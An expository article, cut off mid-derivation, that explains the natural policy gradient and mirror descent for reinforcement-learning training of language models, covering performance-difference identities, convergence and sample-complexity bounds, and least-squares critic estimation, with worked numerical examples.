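# Natural policy gradient and mirror descent for training language models: sample-complexity bounds and distribution shift

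## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Sham Kakade proposed the natural policy gradient in 2001 as an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards what scored well. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of the action's estimated value. It is therefore a case of mirror descent, a general optimisation method that penalises each step for moving far from the current point.

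Laboratories now use reinforcement learning to improve pretrained language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer. Two common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, describe both as approximations of the natural policy gradient. They prove their guarantees for the natural policy gradient but use a simpler method to train models in their experiments. The theory mostly concerns how many updates and sampled responses training needs, and what happens when the text a model learns from is unlike the text it would generate itself.

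### Prompts, responses and rewards

Training needs a set of prompts, such as competition problems with known answers. For each prompt x, the language model generates a response y, and a checker compares its final answer with the known one. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets a higher reward than a good argument with a mistake in the last line.

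A language model does not have one fixed response to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible response and samples from them. A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state is a *policy*, usually written π, so π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The aim of training is to raise the expected reward:

J(π) = average of r(x, y), with x drawn from ρ and y drawn from π(· | x)

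Here ρ is the distribution of prompts. If there are two equally frequent problems, and the model solves one of them 80% of the time and the other 10% of the time, J is 0.45. (Notation varies between papers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write μ for the distribution of prompts, while Setlur and colleagues use μ for a policy that produced stored solutions. In what follows μ always has the second meaning.)

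The *suboptimality gap* of a trained policy is the best achievable J minus the J it reaches. A sample-complexity bound gives a number of samples that is enough to bring this gap to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen ε and δ. The bound holds for every problem that meets its assumptions, including the hardest, so a typical training run may need far fewer samples.

The reward can also come from a second model, fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses, instead of a checker. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of training on human preferences. Setlur and colleagues adapted that paper's proof to rewards of 1 and 0.

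### Two models of generation

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The more detailed of the two standard decision models treats each token as an action. The *state* is the text so far, which starts as the prompt, s₀ = x, and becomes sₕ = (x, y₁, …, yₕ) after h tokens. The policy gives a probability for each possible next token given the state, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each token is one decision, so the *horizon* H is the maximum number of tokens in a response.

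Text generation is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, but an unusually simple one because its transitions are deterministic and known. When a language model emits a token, the next state is the old text with that token added to the end. When a robot pushes a cup, by contrast, the cup may slide or tip over, and the theory needs a probability for each outcome. Chang and colleagues conclude that training can start from any state, because the model can be given a partial response to continue, whereas much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning.

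*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) assigns a reward of 0 to every token except the end-of-sequence token, which receives the reward for the whole response. An error at token 50 may therefore come thousands of tokens before the final reward of 0 that it causes.

Language models are usually trained without discounting, so a correct answer is worth the same after 100 tokens as after 10,000. Most theory of policy gradients instead multiplies a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) work in this setting in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer at token 1,000 would count for about 0.00004 of its full value. Lee and Ryu (2025) point out in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* that much of the existing theory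 does not apply when γ = 1. If a process can also run for ever, a tiny change in the policy can cause a jump in its value. In one of their examples, a policy that stays put for ever is worth 0, while any policy with even a tiny chance of leaving at each step is worth −1, because it eventually leaves. A cap on response length rules this out, because generation stops within H steps and no state comes up twice as the text grows.

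The coarser model treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, after which the episode ends. This is a contextual bandit. Huang and colleagues use it and describe it as an abstraction of one-shot reasoning.

J(π) has the same value in both models, but they divide generation into states and actions differently. If responses are strings of three binary symbols, the token model has seven states in which the policy has a choice (the empty string, two strings of length one and four of length two), each with two actions, while the response model has one state with eight actions. With a real vocabulary and thousands of tokens, the number of possible responses is enormous, so an analysis over whole responses needs a quantity other than their number, such as how often the pretrained model already gives a correct one. The response model also cannot represent a half-written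 solution, except as part of a new, longer prompt.

Both models, as described, cover a single exchange between a user and a language model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) makes this restriction for simplicity. If the language model calls a search engine partway through, the results add text that the policy did not generate, and the transitions are no longer deterministic.

### Value, Q-function and advantage

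Three quantities describe how well things are going partway through a response.

- The *value* V^π(s) is the expected final reward if π generates the rest of the response from state s.
- The *Q-function* Q^π(s, a) is the expected final reward if the next token is a and π generates everything after it.
- The *advantage* A^π(s, a) is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the amount by which token a beats what π does on average in that state.

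If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the value and Q-value are probabilities of ending up correct. Suppose a model completes a half-finished solution correctly 40% of the time, and 55% of the time when the next token is "factorise". The state then has a value of 0.4, and the token has a Q-value of 0.55 and an advantage of 0.15. In any state, the average advantage over tokens sampled from π is zero.

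Transitions are deterministic, so Q^π(s, a) is the value of the text with token a appended, or the reward if a ends the response. A token's advantage is therefore how much it changes the probability of success. In the response model, the Q-value of a response is its reward, and its advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt.

Setlur and colleagues use an example that makes these quantities easy to compute. There is a hidden string of H binary symbols. A response that matches it exactly earns 1 and every other response earns 0, with no credit for getting part of it right. Let π be the uniform policy, which picks each symbol by a fair coin flip. For H = 3 and the hidden string 101, the values along the correct path are these:

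| Text so far | Value V | Q of the correct symbol | Q of the wrong symbol | Advantage of the correct symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

After a wrong symbol, the response can no longer succeed, so every value and advantage is 0. The example poses no difficulty at H = 3, where one random response in eight succeeds. At H = 30, only about one in a billion does, and the correct first symbol has an advantage of about one billionth, which is far too small to detect with any realistic number of samples.

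### KL divergence, and four policies to keep apart

The theory requires a measure of how different two policies are, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), which is the average under p of log(p/q). It is large when q assigns much lower probability than p to outputs that p often produces.

Take two outcomes, with p giving them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and q giving them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms,

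KL(p‖q) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

Swapping the arguments gives KL(q‖p) ≈ 0.51, so their order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. KL(p‖q) is zero only if p and q agree, and infinite if q gives probability zero to something that p can produce.

The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, because log-probabilities add. If μ always emits the hidden string and π₀ picks each binary symbol uniformly at random, each symbol contributes log 2, about 0.69, and the total is H log 2, or about 2.08 for H = 3. Averaging over states instead gives log 2 for any length. Setlur and colleagues mention both conventions, which differ by a factor of H.

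A training run can involve four policies besides the one being trained, and papers do not always use the same names for them.

The *base policy*, π₀, is the pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts.

The *behaviour policy*, μ, is the policy that produced a set of stored solutions. It may be a different model from the base policy or closely related to it. For their main experiments, for example, Setlur and colleagues sampled the base model on each problem until it gave a correct response, which takes 1/p attempts on average if the model succeeds with probability p. For the theory, they then let μ be a policy that reproduces the stored solution to each problem with probability 1.

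The *sampling policy* generates the current batch of training responses. Ideally it is identical to the policy being trained, which makes its responses *on-policy samples*. In practice, as Han and Hu explain, one piece of software generates text and another computes the updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same parameters. If generation and training run in parallel, the sampling policy may also be some updates behind. Many reinforcement learning texts call it the behaviour policy, which can be confused with μ.

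A KL penalty keeps the model close to a *reference policy*. Training then maximises J(π) minus a coefficient times KL(π‖reference), which lowers the objective when the model shifts towards responses that are unlikely under the reference. The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has been trained on example responses but not yet with reinforcement learning (*Knowing When to Quit*, 2026). Huang and colleagues study what changes when the reference is repeatedly updated to the most recent policy instead.

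At the first update of a run, the base, sampling and reference policies are often the same network. Later, the base policy is unchanged, the sampling policy is slightly behind the model being trained, and the reference policy is whichever network the researchers have chosen.

### The performance difference lemma

One identity connects the advantages at single tokens to the difference in expected reward between two policies. Agarwal and colleagues credit it to a 2002 paper by Kakade and John Langford. In the token model it reads

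J(μ) − J(π) = Σ (h = 1 to H) of the average of A^π(sₕ₋₁, yₕ), with x drawn from ρ and y drawn from μ(· | x)

Policy μ generates the responses, and π's advantage function scores each token. The scores are averaged at each step, and the averages are summed over the H steps. The identity holds for any two policies. If a response stops early, the remaining steps contribute zero.

The proof is short when transitions are deterministic. In a response generated by μ, each token's advantage is the change in V^π that the token causes. The intermediate values cancel when the advantages are added, so their sum is the final reward minus V^π at the prompt. Averaging over prompts and over μ's responses turns the final reward into J(μ) and the value at the prompt into J(π). A correct response may contain tokens with negative advantage, which made success less likely for π, but the sum of its advantages can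 never be negative.

In the hidden-string example, let μ emit the correct string and let π be uniform. Then J(μ) = 1 and J(π) = 1/8, a difference of 7/8. The advantages in the table are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 7/8, as expected.

The right-hand side is a sum over steps, and replacing it with an average loses a factor of H. Setlur and colleagues write it as a single expectation over the states that μ visits, with no sum over steps. Read as an average over the three states, that expectation gives 7/24, a third of the true difference. Chang and colleagues write out the sum. Agarwal and colleagues use an average but multiply it by 1/(1 − γ), which corresponds to the horizon in a discounted problem. A missing factor of H is easy to overlook at H = 3 but serious for a response of 10,000 tokens, and it affects how to read any bound that uses the lemma.

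*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) contains a mirrored version, which takes the states from the weaker policy π and the values from the optimal policy. Each term is the value under optimal play that π loses at that step. On the hidden string, π loses 1/2 at the first symbol. Half the time it gets that symbol right and then loses another 1/2 at the second, so the second symbol contributes 1/4 and the third contributes 1/8. The total is again 7/8, but the largest term is now at the start of the string instead of the end.

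The two versions require different data. The mirrored version requires the optimal policy's values in the states the learner visits, and nobody knows these for a hard problem. The first version requires π's own Q-function in the states μ visits. One can estimate it by letting π finish responses and checking the answers. If π is the uniform policy and the hidden string is long, π almost never reaches those states unaided, but a stored solution contains all of them.

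## The natural policy gradient as a mirror-descent step

A language model's policy depends on its parameters θ, a long list of numbers, so training has to turn information about rewards into changes to θ. The most direct way is to compute the gradient ∇J, which is how J changes with each parameter, and take a small step in that direction: θ ← θ + η∇J.

### REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, estimates this gradient from sampled responses. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which turns the gradient into an average that sampling can estimate:

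∇J = average of A(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x), with x drawn from ρ and y drawn from π(· | x)

The vector ∇log π(y | x) is the *score*, the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The formula also works with the reward r in place of the advantage A, because the scores average to zero under π. Subtracting the average reward, however, makes the estimate less noisy. Setlur and colleagues sample n responses to each problem and subtract the group's mean reward. If two of eight responses are correct, those two get an estimated advantage of 0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If all eight fail, every estimated advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

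A second difficulty with the plain gradient, which remains even if the gradient is exact, is that the step depends on how the policy is parameterized. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and a single parameter θ sets the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Then J = p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 the derivative is about 0.001, so with η = 1 a step hardly changes the policy, and the model needs about 1,000 steps to reach a success rate of one half. If we write θ = 10φ and train φ instead, the possible policies and their rewards stay the same. But the derivative with respect to φ is ten times larger, and each unit of φ moves θ by ten, so the same η now moves the policy a hundred times as far. Kakade's *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001) begins with the objection that the plain update sets a change measured in units of θ equal to a gradient measured in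 units of 1/θ.

### The Fisher information matrix

Kakade's remedy was to measure the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. For a small change dθ, the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one is approximately ½ dθᵀF dθ, where

F(θ) = average of ∇log π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s)ᵀ, over the states s that π visits and the actions a it takes there

is the *Fisher information matrix*, with one row and one column for each parameter. Among all steps of the same small length in this sense, the one that raises J the most points along F⁻¹∇J. The natural policy gradient is therefore

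θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η F(θₜ)⁻¹ ∇J(θₜ)

with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse if some changes to θ leave the policy as it was.

In the one-parameter problem, F and the gradient both equal p(1 − p), so each step adds η to the log-odds θ whatever the value of p. With φ as the parameter, F is 100p(1 − p) and the gradient is 10p(1 − p), so the step in φ is η/10 and θ still moves by η.

Kakade tested the update on small control problems. In one, a controller had to hold a noisy one-dimensional system at zero, and Kakade rescaled the policy's parameters by factors of ten. The natural gradient reached a cost of about 22 roughly a thousand times sooner than the plain gradient. Rescaling still altered the natural gradient's learning curves somewhat. A more likely cause than the one Kakade gave is the small multiple of the identity matrix (about 10⁻³) added to F to keep it invertible. Kakade attributed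 the change to the weighting of F by how often each state occurs, but those weights depend on the policy, not on its coordinates.

Another problem had two states, i and j. Staying in i gave a reward of 1, staying in j gave a reward of 2, and the initial policy spent 80% of its time in i. The plain gradient weights each state's contribution by the time spent there, so it first increased the probability of staying in i. The policy then visited j less, which slowed learning there further. The share of time in j fell from 0.2 to about 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stayed at 1 for a long time. The natural gradient reached the optimal policy about ten million times sooner.

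The Fisher information matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, so practical algorithms can only approximate the natural gradient update. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

### The update for a table of probabilities

The update takes a simple form if every state has its own parameters. Suppose there is one number θ(s, a) for each action in each state, and the policy is their softmax:

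π(a | s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(s, b))

Let d(s) be the probability that a response passes through state s. The derivative of J with respect to θ(s, a) is d(s) π(a | s) A(s, a).

The derivative of log π(a | s) with respect to θ(s, b) is 1 − π(b | s) if a = b and −π(b | s) otherwise. Parameters of different states do not interact, so F splits into one block per state. If F adds up the steps of a response instead of averaging them, the block for s is

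d(s) × (diag(π_s) − π_s π_sᵀ)

where π_s is the vector of action probabilities in s.

The natural gradient is a vector w that satisfies Fw = ∇J, and the table of advantages is such a vector. Multiplying the block for s by the advantages gives, for action a,

d(s) × [π(a | s) A(s, a) − π(a | s) × Σ_b π(b | s) A(s, b)]

The sum over b is the policy's average advantage in s, which is zero, and what remains is the gradient. The natural gradient step therefore adds ηA(s, a) to θ(s, a), which multiplies each probability by exp(ηA(s, a)) before normalisation. Q(s, a) differs from A(s, a) only by V(s), which is the same for every action in the state and cancels in the normalisation:

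πₜ₊₁(a | s) = πₜ(a | s) exp(η Q(s, a)) / Zₜ(s)

Here Q is the Q-function of πₜ, and Zₜ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. In the discounted setting of Agarwal and colleagues, the exponent has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). They note that the rule is identical to multiplicative weights, a classical algorithm for online learning.

The visit probability d(s) no longer appears in the update. The plain gradient makes an update a million times smaller in a state that only one response in a million reaches, while the natural gradient updates that state as strongly as any other. This assumes we know Q(s, a) there, but a rarely visited state provides few samples for estimating it.

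*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the multiplicative rule and the natural gradient as equivalent only to first order. Whether they match exactly depends on the coordinates in which the step is taken. A natural gradient step on the softmax parameters gives the exponential update exactly, while a step on the probabilities themselves multiplies them by 1 + ηA, which is close to exp(ηA) when ηA is small.

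### The same rule as a penalised maximisation

Mirror descent leads to the same formula without a Fisher matrix. In each state, choose the distribution p over actions that maximises

⟨Q, p⟩ − (1/η) KL(p‖πₜ)

where ⟨Q, p⟩ is the average of Q(s, a) with a drawn from p. The multiplicative rule implies log πₜ₊₁ = log πₜ + ηQ − log Zₜ, and substituting this into the KL divergence gives an identity that holds for every p:

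η⟨Q, p⟩ − KL(p‖πₜ) = log Zₜ − KL(p‖πₜ₊₁)

The left side is η times the quantity to maximise. On the right side, only the last term depends on p, and it reaches its maximum of zero when p = πₜ₊₁. So the natural policy gradient's next policy, πₜ₊₁, solves the maximisation problem. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log-Linear Policies*, credit this interpretation to a 2017 paper by Neu and colleagues.

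A very large η makes the penalty negligible, and the update approaches the greedy rule of always taking the action with the highest Q-value. A small η keeps the new policy near the old one. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (Li and Wei, 2026) compares the KL divergence with other penalties, such as the squared distance between the two probability vectors. With squared distance and exact values, the algorithm reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of steps. With the KL divergence, it only approaches an optimal policy, because the update multiplies each probability by an exponential, which never turns a positive probability into zero. For the same reason, an action that has probability zero stays at zero.

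The rule gives different policies in the two models of generation. If whole responses are the actions, Q is the reward and the step is πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) exp(η r(x, y)), which Huang and colleagues use as the target of each round of training. In the token model, the step uses the Q-values of partial responses. For the hidden string of three binary symbols from the previous section, with a uniform starting policy and η = 1, one whole-response step raises the success rate from 12.5% to 28.0%. One token-level step raises the probability of the correct symbol to 0.56, 0.62 and 0.73 at the three positions, and the success rate to 25.6%. On a long string, the first whole-response step multiplies the success rate by about 2.7 and the first token-level step by about 2.3. Nearly all of the token-level gain comes from the last few symbols.

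### A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts

Each step of the whole-response rule multiplies the weight of every correct response by e^η and leaves the weight of every incorrect response unchanged, so it multiplies the odds of success by e^η. If the base policy succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000, its odds are 1/999, and after t steps with η = 1 they are eᵗ/999.

| Step t | Success rate | Suboptimality gap | Bound log(1/p)/(ηt) |
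|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.999 | – |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.980 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.871 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 28.8% | 0.712 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 52.3% | 0.477 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.043 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 0.000002 | 0.35 |

The natural gradient takes seven steps to reach a success rate of one half, compared with about 1,000 for the plain gradient on the log-odds. The number of natural-gradient steps grows with log(1/p), where p is the initial success rate, so starting from one in a million would take 14.

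The bound in the last column follows from the identity. Let μ be the base policy restricted to its correct responses, so that J(μ) = 1 and KL(μ‖π₀) = log(1/p), which is 6.9 here. Putting p = μ into the identity and rearranging gives

η J(μ) = KL(μ‖πₜ) − KL(μ‖πₜ₊₁) + log Zₜ

Putting p = πₜ₊₁ into it shows that log Zₜ is at most η J(πₜ₊₁). Together these give

η (J(μ) − J(πₜ₊₁)) ≤ KL(μ‖πₜ) − KL(μ‖πₜ₊₁)

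When we add this up over t steps, the intermediate divergences cancel and the right side is at most KL(μ‖π₀). The success rate never falls, so the last gap is no larger than the average gap, which is at most log(1/p)/(ηt).

The bound roughly predicts when the success rate starts to rise quickly, which is after about log(1/p)/η steps. After that it is far too loose, because it shrinks like 1/t while the true gap shrinks by a factor of about e at every step.

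If steps are exact, this example gives no reason to keep η small, since the model would reach 95.7% in a single step with η = 10. But an exact step uses the reward of every possible response, and a real training run only has a sample. A batch of 64 responses to this problem contains no correct one about 94% of the time.

### The one-step inequality

The example relied on exact rewards. The standard analysis of mirror descent allows the values to be estimates, and it rests on one inequality. Let Q̂ be any estimate of the Q-function with values between 0 and 1, let πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ exp(ηQ̂), and let μ be any policy. Then in every state

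η⟨Q̂, μ − πₜ⟩ ≤ KL(μ‖πₜ) − KL(μ‖πₜ₊₁) + η²/2

The left side is η times the estimated amount by which μ's actions outperform πₜ's. If μ looks much better than the current policy, the step must therefore bring the policy closer to μ, apart from an allowance of η²/2.

The proof begins with the earlier identity, with Q̂ in place of Q. Writing it once for p = μ and once for p = πₜ₊₁, and subtracting, removes log Zₜ and leaves the *three-point identity*:

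η⟨Q̂, μ − πₜ₊₁⟩ = KL(μ‖πₜ) − KL(μ‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ)

This compares μ with the next policy, while the inequality compares μ with the current one. The difference between the two is η⟨Q̂, πₜ₊₁ − πₜ⟩. Let D be the sum over actions of |πₜ₊₁ − πₜ|. No value of Q̂ exceeds 1, so the difference is at most ηD. KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) is at least D²/2 by Pinsker's inequality. The extra terms are therefore at most ηD − D²/2 ≤ η²/2, which completes the proof.

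The inequality becomes a guarantee through the performance difference lemma. Suppose for now that Q̂ is exact. Averaging the left side over the states that μ visits, and adding up the H positions in a response, gives η(J(μ) − J(πₜ)). The divergences of single tokens add up to the divergence of whole responses. Adding up T iterations cancels every intermediate divergence, just as in the example:

J(μ) − average of J(πₜ) over the T iterations ≤ KL(μ‖π₀)/(ηT) + ηH/2

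As η grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The right side is smallest at η = √(2 KL(μ‖π₀)/(HT)), where it equals √(2H KL(μ‖π₀)/T). H is 1 when each action is a whole response. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026) obtain a constant half as large in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*. Shifting the values to lie between −½ and ½ does not change the update, and it reduces the allowance from η²/2 to η²/8.

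This guarantee is much looser than the bound for exact rewards. To bring the gap below 0.1 on the 1-in-1,000 problem, it requires about 1,380 iterations, or 345 with the better constant. The bound in the table requires 70 iterations at η = 1, and the true number is 10. The guarantee is looser because of the allowance in the inequality. In the first step of the example, the inequality permits an excess of 0.5 over the fall in divergence, but the actual excess is less than 0.001.

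### How fast the exact update converges

Agarwal and colleagues compared the natural gradient with the plain gradient for tabular softmax policies and exact gradients, in the discounted setting with rewards of up to 1 per step. They derived how many iterations suffice for a gap of ε. In the table, N_S is the number of states and N_A the number of actions. D∞ is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there.

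| Algorithm | Iterations for a gap of ε |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient on the probabilities | order D∞² N_S N_A / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Plain gradient on softmax parameters | converges eventually, no rate |
| The same with a penalty on small probabilities | order D∞² N_S² N_A² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Natural policy gradient | 2/((1 − γ)²ε) |

The last bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, which matters for text, where the number of states is enormous. In a toy problem with ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and the most favourable D∞, it gives 2,000 iterations. In the same problem, the two bounds for the plain gradient, with the paper's constants, give about 10¹¹ and 10¹³. These are all upper bounds, so the plain gradient may need far fewer iterations, although Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that it can be exponentially slow with softmax parameters.

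The natural gradient's bound assumes a uniform starting policy and a step size η of at least (1 − γ)² log N_A. Without the step-size assumption, the bound on the gap after T iterations is log N_A/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T). Here log N_A is an upper bound on the KL divergence between an optimal policy and the uniform starting policy, so the first term is smaller for a pretrained model that already resembles an optimal policy.

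Because responses have limited length, a finite horizon suits them better than a discount factor. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) proves that the gap in the finite-horizon setting is at most H log N_A/(ηT) + H²/T. This analysis also allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, so values can reach H. If the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, no value exceeds 1, and the same argument gives a bound of KL(μ‖π₀)/(ηT) + H/T, where μ is an optimal policy.

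Increasing the step size at each iteration gives faster convergence. Barua and Khodadadian show that multiplying η by H/(H − 1) each time gives *linear convergence*, in which the bound on the gap shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. The factor is at best 1 − 1/H, and at that rate, dividing the bound by 100 takes about 4,600 iterations for a horizon of 1,000. Li and Wei review results showing that even with a constant step size, the gap eventually falls exponentially, like exp(−ηΔt), where Δ is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In the 1-in-1,000 example Δ is 1, which explains the factor of e per step.

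The early phase can still be slow. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) proves that with η = 1/H the exact update needs at least H² log N_A/(128ε) iterations on some problems, which matches the paper's upper bound up to a constant. In these problems, every action has a small chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 at each remaining step, and one action has a slightly better chance than the others. The Q-values are nearly equal, so each multiplication barely changes the actions' relative probabilities. For language models, the bound is less severe than the H² suggests, because if the rewards are rescaled so that their total lies between 0 and 1, this step size becomes η = 1 and the bound becomes H log N_A/(128ε). The general lower bound is also inversely proportional to η, so it is stronger evidence against small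 constant steps than against the natural gradient.

### Why a fitted critic changes the rate from 1/T to 1/√T

The gaps in the exact results shrink like 1/T, while the one-step inequality leads to 1/√T, because the two treat log Zₜ differently. With exact values, log Zₜ is never more than η times the value of the next policy, so a large log Zₜ means a real improvement. The success rate cannot exceed 1, so the total improvement is bounded, and the proof can use that total to bound everything that moving the policy adds to the gap. Agarwal and colleagues apply this argument in every state.

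With a fitted critic, log Zₜ depends on the critic's estimates. If the critic overrates an incorrect response, the update makes that response more likely, which raises the policy's estimated success rate while its true success rate falls. Improvement is no longer guaranteed, so the proof must include the η²/2 term at every step, and balancing 1/(ηT) against η gives 1/√T. *An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for a different algorithm, with one term that shrinks as the step size and the number of iterations grow, one that grows with the step size, and the errors of the fitted actor and critic.

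Agarwal and colleagues note that their bound for fitted critics gives a rate of 1/√T even when every error is zero, which is slower than the 1/T they had proved for exact gradients. They suggest that a faster rate needs tighter control of the error at each iteration. Yuan and colleagues later proved a rate of 1/T with any constant step size, and linear convergence with growing steps, for fitted critics and a simple class of policies. In both cases the gap falls only to a floor set by the critic's error, and the proofs need further assumptions about which states the policies visit. The slower rate therefore comes from the basic analysis and may not describe how the algorithm behaves.

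Increasing the step size η also becomes riskier, because a large η amplifies errors in Q̂ as much as real differences in action values. One of the schedules in Barua and Khodadadian's November paper doubles the number of samples whenever it doubles the step size.

### When states share parameters

A language model uses one set of parameters to produce the next-token probabilities for every possible text, so a change that helps in one state can do harm in another. The natural gradient F⁻¹∇J still exists, and the exponential formula still solves the penalised maximisation in each state separately, but the parameters may be unable to produce all of those solutions at once.

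The smallest example has two prompts, with correct answers "yes" and "no", and one parameter that sets the log-odds of "yes" for both. Mirror descent applied to each prompt separately would add η to the log-odds on the first and subtract η on the second. If the first prompt makes up 70% of the training set, the natural gradient adds 0.4η on both. The frequency of each prompt, which cancelled out for the tabular policy, now determines the direction of the update.

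Kakade showed in 2001 that the natural gradient is the vector w for which w · ∇log π(a | s) best fits the Q-values, in mean squared error over the states and actions that the policy produces. For a tabular policy, the fit can be exact up to a constant in each state. For log-linear policies, which take the softmax of a linear function of fixed features, Yuan and colleagues show that the update is still a mirror-descent step in every state, but with the fitted values in place of the true Q-values. For a neural network, the update is only approximately such a step, and only for small steps. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) cautions that the natural gradient may need modification if the class of policies is restricted.

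The proof can fail when states share parameters, a problem Li and colleagues call *contextual coupling*. With a tabular policy, the telescoping argument applies to each state separately, so it holds for any mixture of states, including the unknown mixture that μ visits. With shared parameters, an algorithm can control only an average over the states in its data, and a low average may combine large losses in some states with gains in others. If μ visits the states with large losses more often than they appear in the data, the guarantee fails. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen with any amount of data. They construct two one-step problems where any update based only on statistics of a fixed data set remains worse than the comparison policy by a constant amount on at least one of them, even with an exact critic and any number of iterations.

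One solution is to assume compatibility, meaning that the policy's scores can represent the critic's advantages. The gap, measured using the critic, is then at most a term of order √(KL(μ‖π₀)/T) plus the average error of that representation. Because squared error is nonnegative, the error on the data also bounds the error on μ's states, up to a factor that depends on the density ratio between the two distributions.

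Stored solutions avoid part of the problem because their states are the ones μ visits, so the density ratio is 1, but the representation error remains. In Li and colleagues' small simulation of this favourable case, the least-squares update levelled off at a policy worse than the comparison policy. An update that only had to match the advantages on average, instead of action by action, came close to the comparison policy's performance. In this setting, that second update amounts to a step of behaviour cloning, which imitates the comparison policy's actions.

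## Estimating the critic from samples

The mirror-descent update needs a Q-value for every possible next token, but a training run only provides final rewards for the responses that the model samples. A *critic* is a function that estimates the Q-values from those rewards. Some algorithms for language models use the average reward of a group of responses instead of a critic, but the sample-based guarantees for the natural policy gradient depend on how accurate the critic is and in which states.

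### Fitting a Q-function by least squares

Each training example for the critic starts with a state s and an action a. The current policy π generates the rest of the response, and a checker returns the final reward z. The expected value of z is Q^π(s, a) by definition, so a single z is an unbiased but very noisy estimate. For example, if Q^π(s, a) is 0.3, z is 1 in 30% of completions and 0 in the others.

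After N examples, the critic is the function f in some class F that minimizes the sum of (f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − zᵢ)². Least squares works with such noisy labels because the mean of z, which is the Q-value, minimizes the average squared distance to z. The class F might contain all tables of values, all linear functions of some fixed features, or all neural networks of a given size. A table needs separate samples for each state and action. Functions that share parameters across states can also give estimates for states that no sample reached.

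In the discounted setting, Agarwal and colleagues obtain unbiased samples by stopping each rollout with probability 1 − γ at every step and summing the rewards without discounting. A rollout survives t steps with probability γᵗ, so the expected sum equals the discounted return. Yuan and colleagues point out that fitting advantages instead of Q-values takes twice as many samples, because each advantage also needs an estimate of V(s). For the linear critics they study, it also multiplies the computation in each gradient step of the fit by the number of actions, which for a language model is the vocabulary size.

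### How many samples the fit needs

Suppose F is finite and contains the true Q^π, all rewards and values lie between 0 and 1, and the N pairs (s, a) are independent draws from a distribution ν. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the least-squares critic Q̂ satisfies

average of (Q̂(s, a) − Q^π(s, a))², with (s, a) drawn from ν ≤ 256 log(2|F|/δ) / N

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. Setlur and colleagues rely on this bound, which comes from a lemma in Song and colleagues' *Hybrid RL* (2022). The constant is 64(L + M)² in the form that *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) gives, where L limits the size of the labels and M the size of the functions. Both are 1 here.

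The bound shrinks like 1/N, which is faster than the 1/√N of many statistical guarantees. To see why, compare a wrong candidate f with the truth on a single example. The squared error of f exceeds that of Q by

(f − z)² − (Q − z)² = (f − Q)(f + Q − 2z)

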